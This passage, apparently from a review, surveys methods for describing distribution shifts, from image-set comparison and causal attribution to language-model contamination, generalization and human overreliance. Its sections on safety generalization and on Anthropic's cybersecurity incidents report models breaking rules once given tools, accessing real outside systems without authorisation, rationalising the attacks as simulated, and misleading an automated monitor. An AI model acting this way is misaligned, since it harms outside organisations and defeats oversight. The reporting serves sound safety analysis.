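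General-purpose models are also poor at interpreting X-rays. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray collections, and VisDiff's top description was right only 2% of the time. Their program, RadDiff, uses models trained on medical images, examines the images as well as the captions, and repeats the search while zooming in on relevant regions. Its top description was right 47% of the time, and 23% on the hardest pairs. More than half of the improvement came from switching to medical models and instructions. But Shen and colleagues sorted the images by what radiologists had written in their reports. Radiologists seldom mention a scanner's response function there, so the 47% is weak evidence that RadDiff would identify one.

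### Comparing one concept at a time

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to compare two sets without captions. This network rewrites another network's features as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. After training, each number tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sets of texts using a dictionary of about 61,500 labelled concepts. For each concept, they subtracted the share of documents that contained it in one set from the share in the other. On film descriptions with known genres, the top five concepts scored an average of 0.75, where 1 means the right answer and 0.5 a related one. Using a language model to find the differences cost two to eight times as much.

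Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, apply the idea to two sets of images, A and B. The program of the same name works as follows:

1. CLIP converts every image into features.
2. A sparse autoencoder converts the features into a list of concept activations.
3. For each concept $j$, the program makes a histogram of the activations in each set, $\pi_j^A$ and $\pi_j^B$, and measures how far apart the two histograms are.
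4. It discards concepts that are very active in both sets, such as "dog" when every image shows a dog, and concepts that respond to a mixture of unrelated things.
5. It names each remaining concept with the closest matches in CLIP's feature space from a list of 20,000 common English words.
6. It reports the five concepts that differ most in each direction, using the average activation to determine which set has more of each.

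The distance in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}_j = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_j^A \,\|\, \eta_j) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_j^B \,\|\, \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j = \tfrac12(\pi_j^A + \pi_j^B),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The divergence is zero if the histograms match, and it gives extra weight to concepts that are absent from one set. If a concept is simply present or absent in each image, a rise from 0% to 5% of images produces a divergence about 14 times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%.

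Flora and colleagues tested this on sparse differences. In one example, every photograph in both sets shows a dog, but only set A has dogs with surfboards and only set B has dogs with motorcycles. The distinguishing photographs made up between about 5% and 50% of a set. The score was the similarity in meaning between the true label and the closest of the top five concepts, with 1 for a perfect match. Over 90 pairs of sets, LatentDiff's mean score was 0.548 and VisDiff's was 0.298. VisDiff tended to do worse as the distinguishing object became rarer, which one would expect from a method that captions small random samples.

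This is a clear improvement, but with a score of 0.548, LatentDiff's answers are still far from reliable. For one pair, it returned "Pasture" where the true label was "horse", which scored 0.58. When Flora and colleagues required the exact word, it appeared among LatentDiff's top five answers only 23.9% of the time. The program's answers are therefore best treated as hints.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

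Comparing concepts can miss a difference if the autoencoder has no concept for it. For example, if no concept corresponds to a scanner's response function, a change in that function may spread over many loosely related concepts. Each might then change too little to rank highly, and any that did rank highly would have misleading names.

LatentDiff has a second branch that does not use the dictionary. It trains a small classifier on CLIP's features to distinguish images in A from images in B, and uses the classifier's odds to estimate a density ratio, as likelihood-ratio scores do for single inputs. It then selects the ten images with the highest ratio of A's density to B's, which are the most typical of A, and the ten with the lowest, which are the most typical of B. It captions only these 20 images, and a language model summarises how the two groups of captions differ. Because the classifier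 scores every image, a rare difference is much more likely to appear among these 20 than in a random sample.

Combining three answers from the dictionary with two from the density-ratio branch raised the mean similarity to 0.678. Five answers from the density-ratio branch alone scored 0.615. The combination scored higher than either branch alone, but it is unclear which branch is better alone because Flora and colleagues also report 0.468 for the density-ratio branch.

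The density-ratio branch can't recover a property missing from CLIP's features, and a general captioning model might describe all 20 X-rays as "a chest X-ray". Even then, the staff would have the ten most distinctive new images and could ask the radiographers where they had taken them. Their answers could well identify the second scanner sooner than any caption.

### Rising and falling attributes

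Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, use a simpler comparison that needs no autoencoder. They start with a list of attributes, such as "gray" or "striped", and use CLIP to score how well each attribute $j$ fits each image $x$. They then subtract the average score $s_j$ in the old set from the average in the new one:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_{x \in \text{new}} s_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}\sum_{x \in \text{old}} s_j(x).$$

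Sorting the attributes by $\Delta_j$ shows which rose and which fell. When the old set contained photographs and the new one sketches, "colorless", "gray" and "cartoon" rose, while the names of colours fell. Gare and colleagues then added the five attributes that rose most to CLIP's prompts, as in "a cartoon photo of a strawberry". CLIP's accuracy on the sketches was 35.3% with these prompts, compared with 33.3% with prompts like "a photo of a strawberry", so the attributes described something that affected the model.

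The method can only find attributes on the list. Averaging also dilutes rare changes. If "dark" scored 2 points higher on every image from the second scanner, its average would rise by 0.1 points over a whole day's images and by about 0.6 points among the flagged ones. Attribute scores also tend to be correlated. Gare and colleagues note that images scoring high on "ripe" also score high on "red", so redder photographs could raise the "ripe" score even if the fruit were no riper.

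### Causal attribution for recorded variables

Many models take a table of recorded variables as input, and there the staff can ask which variable changed first. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, describe a company that predicts which customers will leave. Its engineers draw a causal graph, with arrows from each variable to those it affects. For example, a customer's age affects how active the customer is. The joint distribution then splits into one mechanism per variable,

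$$P(X_1, \dots, X_m) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \text{PA}_j),$$

where $\text{PA}_j$ stands for the direct causes of $X_j$. A shift means that at least one of these mechanisms has changed. To find out which, a program replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones in different orders and averages the effect of each replacement. These averages are called Shapley values.

Suppose 80% of young customers and 50% of older ones used to be active, and 20% of customers were young, so 56% were active overall. Now 40% of customers are young and only 45% of older ones are active, while the rate for young customers is unchanged, so 59% are active overall. The change in age mix raises overall activity by 6 points if it happens before the change in older customers' behaviour, and by 7 points if it happens after. Averaging the two gives the age mix a contribution of +6.5 points. The same calculation gives −3.5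 points for the change in older customers' behaviour. A monitor of overall activity would show only the net rise of 3 points, which looks harmless.

This requires a record of the relevant variables and a correct graph, and the hospital has no record of the scanner. If average brightness were in the graph, the program could show that the patients' ages didn't explain the darker images, but it could not identify the scanner as the cause. Leest and colleagues include "cannot determine" as a possible outcome for such cases. They have not yet tested their plan on real systems.

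*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each variable contributes to the model's predictions on old and new data. This method focuses on changes that affect the model's behaviour, but it too can only identify variables in the table.

### Correlates and harmless differences

An accurate description may name only a correlate of the cause. Models trained on ImageNet are 11 to 14% less accurate on ImageNetV2, a later collection meant to match it. VisDiff's top description of the newer images was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues suggest that the newer set includes photographs from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly. But the description doesn't show whether filters, the presence of people or something else, perhaps unrelated to style, caused the drop in accuracy.

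Shen and colleagues' work on race has the same gap. They trained a network to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays, then used RadDiff to compare images the network confidently labelled White with those it confidently labelled Asian. Many of the differences involved medical devices, such as the position of a catheter's tip. They conclude that such models rely largely on non-biological cues. This is plausible, but they did not alter the devices in the images and check whether predictions changed.

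Other descriptions identify a real but harmless difference, like the slant of the sixes in MNIST. The hospital's second scanner might print the letter that marks the patient's left side in a new font. The description "a different letter L" would then let staff pick out all the new images, but covering the letter would not prevent any misreadings.

Variables that are absent from the inputs, such as diagnostic criteria, still cannot be identified. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that ignoring such variables can make estimates of a language model's performance too optimistic.

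### Changing only the named property

Developers can check a description by running a stress test, like those they run before release, on examples collected or altered to differ only in the property the description names.

Zhong and colleagues, for example, used a program that reported that the spam in a standard dataset contained more links than the ordinary messages did. They ran ten of their own work messages containing links through a spam filter trained on that dataset. The filter classified all ten as spam, but none after they deleted the links. The sample is small, but they tested each message with and without its links, so differences in topic or style cannot explain the result.

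Collected examples are less conclusive because other properties may vary too. VisDiff's output suggested that two image classifiers did worse on photographs with people. Dunlap and colleagues used an object detector to find such photographs, and the classifiers' accuracy on them was 2.7 and 3.6 percentage points lower. This result supports VisDiff's description, but photographs with people may also be more cluttered.

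Gare and colleagues tested the effect of colour on CLIP using images from web searches for phrases such as "purple lemon". CLIP's accuracy on fruit and vegetables fell from 81% on ordinary photographs to 51% on these images. They attribute the whole drop to colour, but some of the images are sketches and drawings, which could account for part of it. Recolouring the original photographs would have better isolated the effect of colour.

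### Testing the second scanner

Suppose the programs suggest three descriptions of the hospital's flagged images: a different letter L, darker images, and lower contrast in the lungs. An engineer thinks that a linear response function could explain the low contrast. The staff take 200 old images with known diagnoses, of which the model misreads 20, and make three altered copies of each. The results might look like this:

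| Change to the same 200 images | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| New letter L | 20 | 21 |
| All pixels darker by the same factor | 20 | 25 |
| Linear response function | 20 | 68 |

The new letter is harmless, and uniform darkening explains little. The response function raises the error rate to 34%, close to the 40% on the second scanner's real images. The remaining gap could be due to chance or to something the simulation left out.

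The staff should also confirm the result on real images while holding the patients' anatomy fixed, because the two scanners may receive different patients. If the second scanner is in the emergency department, its patients may be sicker and their X-rays harder to read. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes a change of scanner from a change of patients by treating anatomy as an unobserved variable $Z$. A change of scanner alters $P(X \mid Z)$, the distribution of images that a given anatomy produces, whereas a change of patients alters $P(Z)$.

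Scanning every patient on both scanners would show whether the scanner affects the error rate, but it would expose patients to extra radiation. The hospital could instead assign suitable patients to one scanner or the other at random, which makes the two groups similar on average. With 50 patients per scanner and error rates of 10% and 40%, the expected difference is about 3.7 standard errors, so a small trial would probably be enough. If the error rates were similar, the staff should look for a change in the patients instead. If the rates differed as expected, the staff could record the scanner used for every image, have doctors read all the images from the new one, and collect those images to retrain the model.

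## Language models trained on much of the web

Developers of a large language model can rarely describe their training data as simply as the developers of the hospital's model, who know that every image came from one scanner. They first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further on example conversations, problems with checkable answers and requests it should refuse. Most companies don't publish these data, so outsiders can't look up what a model was trained on. The model also has several training distributions, and an input can be typical of one and unlike anything in another.

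### New sentences that are easy

A string's absence from the training text is almost no evidence that it is out of distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens, and a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens contains fewer than $5 \times 10^{12}$ of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but sensible new sentences are easy to write. "My aunt keeps her spare accordion in a disused lighthouse" has probably never appeared online, yet a current model can easily answer a question about where the accordion is.

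It is therefore unclear what should count as OOD for such a model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as blurry because the training text is so broad. A forum post, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, proposes several kinds of departure instead of one boundary. Three of them are useful here, with invented examples:

| Departure | Example | What someone must know to recognise it |
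|---|---|---|
| A value beyond the training range | A sum with 60-digit numbers, if training stopped at 20 digits | The range in the training data |
| A new combination of familiar values | A tenancy agreement in Welsh verse | Which combinations the training data contain |
| Ordinary for pretraining, unlike the fine-tuning data | A harmful request inside a spreadsheet, if safety training used only chat | What each stage of training contained |

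The first two resemble definitions that also apply to X-rays. The third arises because language models are trained in stages. The post, whose title describes it as speculation, suggests that a model facing such an input may stop using what it learned in fine-tuning and revert to behavior it learned in pretraining.

Developers can measure the third kind of departure if they have both versions of the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that compares the probabilities they give to a text:

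$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x) - \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x).$$

This score is a likelihood ratio that uses the pretrained model as the proxy for unfamiliar text. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on radiology reports. If a new report has a log-probability of −60 before fine-tuning and −40 after, its score is −20. If a poem goes from −80 to −95, its score is +15. The score is harder to interpret if the later training used rewards, because the model learned to produce text that earns rewards rather than to imitate a particular set of texts.

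### Safety training that doesn't carry over

Several experiments have found departures of this third kind. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared identical prompts with and without access to tools. The models refused in text-only chat but sometimes broke the rules when they had tools, in some cases while writing a refusal. A detector that read only the prompt could not have distinguished the two conditions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar result, in which standard training from human feedback corrected a misaligned model in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent.

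*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) proposes that safety generalizes poorly because safe behaviour depends on the task in a complicated way. If a quadcopter's destination moves slightly, for example, the direct route barely changes, but a route that avoids a forbidden area may have to switch to the other side of it. The paper's experiments trained programs to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in settings that included a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-relations work. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was much harder to imitate on new tasks.

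*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness. This doesn't contradict the other results, because it concerns further training rather than unfamiliar tasks.

Close resemblance between training data and a test may even be a sign that the training will generalize poorly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training on dilemmas similar to a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate automated audits. Training on documents about the model's principles and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour more widely, although these texts looked very different from the test.

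### Searching the training data

A few groups publish their training data, so researchers can check what a model was trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used across every stage of an open model's training. It finds the longest passages in a response that occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarer ones and shows the documents they come from. The search takes about 4.5 seconds per response. In one case, a step in the model's answer to a competition mathematics problem appeared verbatim in the later training data. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match doesn't show that the document caused the output.

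Exact search can also reveal test questions that leaked into training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched 45.6 terabytes of text and found non-trivial overlap with 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks. But exact search can't find paraphrases. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched the full pretraining data of two small model families by meaning. They measured how similar each output was to the data and compared the result with the same measure for new human writing. In longer passages, word-for-word overlap fell to zero even when the output paraphrased the data, which made the outputs look more original than they were.

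In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that teach a model enough to solve a test question even if they are worded differently. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data of Olmo 3, another open model. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, an easier one. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

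They then fine-tuned the model on versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and tested it on the other half. They used TrueDetective, a related benchmark, as a control.

| Extra training data | Accuracy on the other half of MuSR | Accuracy on TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies of the first half | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Rewritten versions of the first half | 87.9% | 29.8% |
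| Similar texts that were not duplicates | 68.6% | 25.1% |

The model had improved on unseen questions, but only on those of the same type. The control is weak evidence because the model scored near chance on TrueDetective throughout. On MBPP, training on rewritten problems did raise the score on a related benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on the texts in the last row barely helped, even though they were the nearest in the corpus by a standard similarity measure, which suggests that distance can be a poor measure of unfamiliarity.

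One reply is that developers no longer need models to handle unfamiliar tasks if they can include every common task in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this may be enough to make a model useful, but want developers to say they are doing it. This strategy is reasonable for tasks that people can list, but offers less protection against variables nobody has thought of.

Corpus search has the same weakness. It requires already having an input to search for, and it shows whether similar text exists, but not which property is missing from the corpus.

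### Training a model from scratch

Researchers who create all the training data know exactly what is missing from it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* did this with strings of letters and two operations. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step. The researchers then varied the task, the length and the format separately.

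On familiar pairs of operations, the models got 100% of the answers and steps exactly right. They got 0.01% right on a new pairing of familiar operations and 0% on pairs with an unfamiliar operation. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Inserting a meaningless token also caused errors. But the models quickly learned the new operations when about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training showed them.

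The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that these results are weak evidence about real reasoning models. The model in the version he read had only about 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He adds that applying a fixed rule takes only computation, without weighing different approaches, and that people also reason badly outside their own fields. The current version of the paper partly addresses the objection about size by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and reporting similar trends in two larger models after fine-tuning. The objection about fixed rules still seems right. The training data were also very narrow, and a model that has seen only three pairs of operations is unlikely to learn a general rule for combining them.

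The paper's theory doesn't settle the matter either. It bounds the average loss on new data by

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ the allowed chance that the bound fails. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If every test question uses a pair of operations that never occurs in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, which any model satisfies. It is also 1 whether the operations themselves are familiar or not, so the theorem can't explain why some new tasks are harder than others.

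In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions. Rewarding the models for solving problems with 11 to 14 steps extended what they could do, while rewarding them on problems of the lengths seen in pretraining only made them more reliable at what they could already solve.

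They also varied the setting of the stories, such as a zoo or a school. When the simplest problems in a second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning didn't carry the skill over to that setting. At 1% it did, even for problems with 20 steps. So a difference of less than one percentage point in the pretraining data can determine whether later training carries a skill over to a new setting, and users of a commercial model can't look up that percentage.

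### Typos and invented languages

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) connected a controlled study to commercial models. They trained a small model on computer-written children's stories that should contain no typos, so any typo was out-of-distribution by design. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found nearly 30% more active concepts in the model's features when every word had a typo.

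They turned this into a score for single inputs:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

$x$ stands for the network's features, $\hat{x}$ for the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and $s$ for the usual reconstruction error. The second term adds up the activations $z_i$, giving more weight to concepts that are rarely active. A concept active in 1% of training examples has a weight of 4.6, compared with 2.2 for one active in 10%. The score is relative to the autoencoder's training data, which for Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model, consisted of a million chat conversations. An input could therefore score highly there and still be common on the web.

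Putting typos in 5% of the words in a standard set of exam questions lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small commercial reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its reasoning usually suggested that it had noticed the typos. Because the web is full of typos, these large drops from a small change show that the models are sensitive to typos, not that the training data lacked them.

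Other models have handled much stranger text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving any examples. They designed the rules so that a correct answer would be unlikely as ordinary text. At least one model clearly followed each rule they report on, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. This is good evidence that models can do more than copy familiar word patterns, though performance varied a lot between models.

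These results are compatible with the failures on letter strings. A web-trained model can often use an explanation of a new operation, whereas the small models had no language in which anyone could give them one. But whoever writes the explanation must know what is new.

All these experimenters chose which variables to change. They can show that a model fails when a particular property changes, and how much data would fix the failure, but not how many other properties would also make the model fail if changed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* lists changes of language and cultural context among the changes it left out.

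### A setting that testers took to be fixed

Testers can also identify a variable but be wrong about its value. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The variable in these tests was whether the environment was real. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet.

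This variable changes which action is right, since a step that is harmless in an exercise can hurt someone outside it. It was also visible in the inputs, which contained considerable evidence that the systems were real. One model kept stating that it was in a simulation. When investigators replayed the incident with clearer evidence, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another stopped once it concluded that its surroundings were real, though in most replays it continued. A third recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.

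An unfamiliar setting is therefore only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment also blames biased reasoning and recklessness. As evidence of bias, it reports that fresh copies of the first model, shown single pieces of evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

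The wrong record also hampered the search for incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. This search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which a model also had internet access. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, regardless of what the records listed, and found no other cases as serious.

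Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one. The model involved in the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the new test is also a simulation. In a replica of that incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Testers can't easily learn what a model does in a real setting without risking real harm.

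### Training models to be cautious

If developers can't list every unfamiliar situation, they might train the model to recognise when it is in one and act carefully. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* proposes that a model should ask for help when it is unsure or in an unfamiliar situation, and do something safe until help arrives. Plaut argues that more training can't remove the need for such caution. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't know whether breaking a vase would matter.

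Plaut and his collaborators tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the wall. They then used several detectors to decide when to hand control to a mentor. The more sophisticated OOD detectors did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules did best. One was to hand over control when the program's highest action probability was low. The other was to hand over with a fixed probability at every step, which made a handover more likely the longer a level took. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because reaching the wall does no harm.

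Language models carry some information about their own uncertainty. In tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, chat models' probabilities did not match how often they were right, but right answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. A model that gave every right answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8 would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two perfectly.

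For agents, the group added a few sentences instructing the model to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. This is promising, but the experiment did not test a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so it isn't clear that the option to quit caused the improvement.

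Under certain assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states can provably come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. If its total requests grew with the square root of time, for instance, it would ask 100 times in the first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in the first million (0.1%). The proof assumes that lessons transfer between similar situations and that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, but nobody has such a measure for language models.

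A second theorem covers agents that have no mentor but can fall back on a safe action. It assumes that the value of acting doesn't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. The cybersecurity incidents are hard to reconcile with this assumption, because one wrong setting turned an exercise into an attack on real systems.

One practical objection is that a single supervisor can answer only so many requests. Plaut replies that developers shouldn't deploy agents in high-stakes work unless people can at least partly supervise them. Another is that a misaligned model might hide its uncertainty. Plaut intends the method as part of training a model to be aligned, not as a way to detect a misaligned one.

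A model that wrongly treats a situation as familiar is a bigger problem. The model in the most serious incident repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, so a rule to ask for help when unsure might never have applied. Its reasoning also misled an automated monitor that read it. A rule about permission may work better because it applies whether or not the model recognises its surroundings as unfamiliar. When investigators replayed the incident involving the real company and added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

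## How people rely on a model when its inputs have shifted

A radiologist at the hypothetical hospital sees the model's answer before signing each report, and so might still catch a misreading that no detector flagged. Whether this works depends on how often radiologists accept wrong answers. Researchers call this overreliance, and they call rejecting correct answers underreliance. Someone who simply trusts the model less will accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones, so an experiment has to measure both. Nearly all the evidence comes from people recruited online, not from doctors.

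### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) write in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that researchers had usually tested people on inputs that resembled the training data, where a model does best. They ran three tasks with 1,296 participants each. In two of them, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, or would reoffend within two years. In the third, they chose one of five professions for the subject of a short biography. The models had trained only on defendants aged at least 25 (26 in the reoffending task) and on biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were out-of-distribution (OOD). Each participant judged ten in-distribution (ID) cases and ten OOD cases, which the interface did not label as ID or OOD.

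The table shows how often the models were right, and how often participants were right without any help from them.

| Task | People, ID | Model, ID | People, OOD | Model, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Other participants saw the model's predictions and explanations, either only during practice or during both practice and the test. On the release task, participants agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often for OOD defendants, and matched fewer of its wrong answers. The same drop appeared among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so at least part of it came from how often people's own guesses happened to match the model's, rather than from healthy suspicion of the model. On the reoffending task, agreement did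 not fall significantly in two of the three conditions that displayed predictions during the test.

On the profession task, participants agreed with the model slightly more often on the short biographies, although the model was less accurate on them. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model because the short texts contained too little information. That explanation is doubtful, since unaided participants did better on the short biographies than on the long ones. The extra agreement was mostly with correct predictions, so it did no harm here.

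Having a person check the model also gave little protection. Participants who saw the model's predictions never significantly outperformed the model alone on OOD cases, and they did worse than the model on the profession task.

Liu and colleagues also tested interactive explanations, which let participants change a defendant's age or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. Compared with fixed explanations, these did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions or improve accuracy, though participants in the two criminal-justice tasks found them more useful. One likely reason they did not improve decisions is that they showed how the model used an input, but not whether it had trained on similar inputs. The model would give a prediction for a defendant aged 20 just as it would for one aged 40.

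These results have limits. The younger defendants were harder for both people and the model to judge, and judges may behave differently from online workers. Knowing about a shift may also change how people behave. Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance under covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, and Liu and colleagues note that its participants knew about the shift. The hospital's radiologists don't know about theirs, because nobody has told them about the second scanner.

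### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who don't know how accurate a model is still have to decide how much to trust it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people base that decision on how often the model agrees with them. In the first experiment, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and then gave a final one. They never learned whether their answers or the model's were right.

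The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. The majority answer was right for 14 of them and wrong for 6. Lu and Yin invented three models that agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but all three were 70% accurate. A participant who assumed that their own confident answers were correct would have estimated the first model's accuracy at 40% and the last one's at 100%.

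Participants then saw ten cases on which people tended to be unsure, and the three models gave identical answers to these. Participants relied more on the model that had agreed with them more. When they initially disagreed with a model, they switched to its answer more often if it was the 100% model than if it was the 40% model, by about half a standard deviation. The trend was the same whether the model was right or wrong, so earlier agreement increased both correct and incorrect reliance.

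In the second experiment, 466 people learned the model's overall accuracy, 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Accuracy then affected their reliance, and earlier agreement had no significant effect. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) examined how laypeople respond to a model's stated accuracy on held-out data and, as Liu and colleagues report, found that both stated and observed accuracy can affect trust. Stating a model's accuracy helps only while the figure is correct. Radiologists who remember that the model scored 90% before release may keep relying on that number for images on which the model scores 60%.

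The third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement lowered reliance if people had also been confident when they agreed, but made no significant difference if they had mostly agreed on cases where they were unsure. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of.

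### Where the habit fails

Judging a model by agreement isn't foolish. Suppose a person is right on a share $h$ of yes-or-no cases, the model is right on a share $m$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on a share

$$a = hm + (1-h)(1-m).$$

If $h$ and $m$ are both 0.9, the person and the model agree on 82% of cases. Someone who treats the agreement rate as the model's accuracy will slightly underestimate it, but will still rank better models above worse ones. If the person and the model make the same mistakes, agreement can greatly overstate the model's accuracy, as with the speed-dating model that agreed with the majority every time.

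A shift creates a further problem if it affects only cases where the user has no firm view. Suppose a fifth of the hospital's X-rays are so clear that any radiologist is sure of the diagnosis, and the model reads 98% of these correctly whichever scanner took them. On the remaining images, it is right 88% of the time for the first scanner and about 50% for the second. Its overall accuracy is then 90% on one scanner and 60% on the other, as before. But a radiologist who judges the model by the clear images will see the same excellent record on both scanners, and will then trust it on the unclear images from the second, where it is no better than chance. Lu and Yin did not test a shift of this kind, but they identify the general risk that people extend their view of a model from one type of case to another.

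Agreement can also make people too sure of a single diagnosis. Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray moves a radiologist from even odds of pneumonia to 4 to 1, and the model gives the same odds. The combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%, if the two had used separate evidence, but they are still 4 to 1, or 80%, if both were reacting to the same shadow. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who treat such overlapping evidence as independent. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, so withholding its answer is better, while a sufficiently capable AI still helps. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that after a shift, a model that used to help its users could start making their decisions worse, even if they use it exactly as before.

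### Learning to correct a misleading confidence

A model's stated confidence can also become misleading after a shift. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer. Participants were not told that the AI was right half the time, or how its confidence related to its accuracy.

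Each participant met one of four versions of the AI. The table shows how often they judged it correctly.

| The AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

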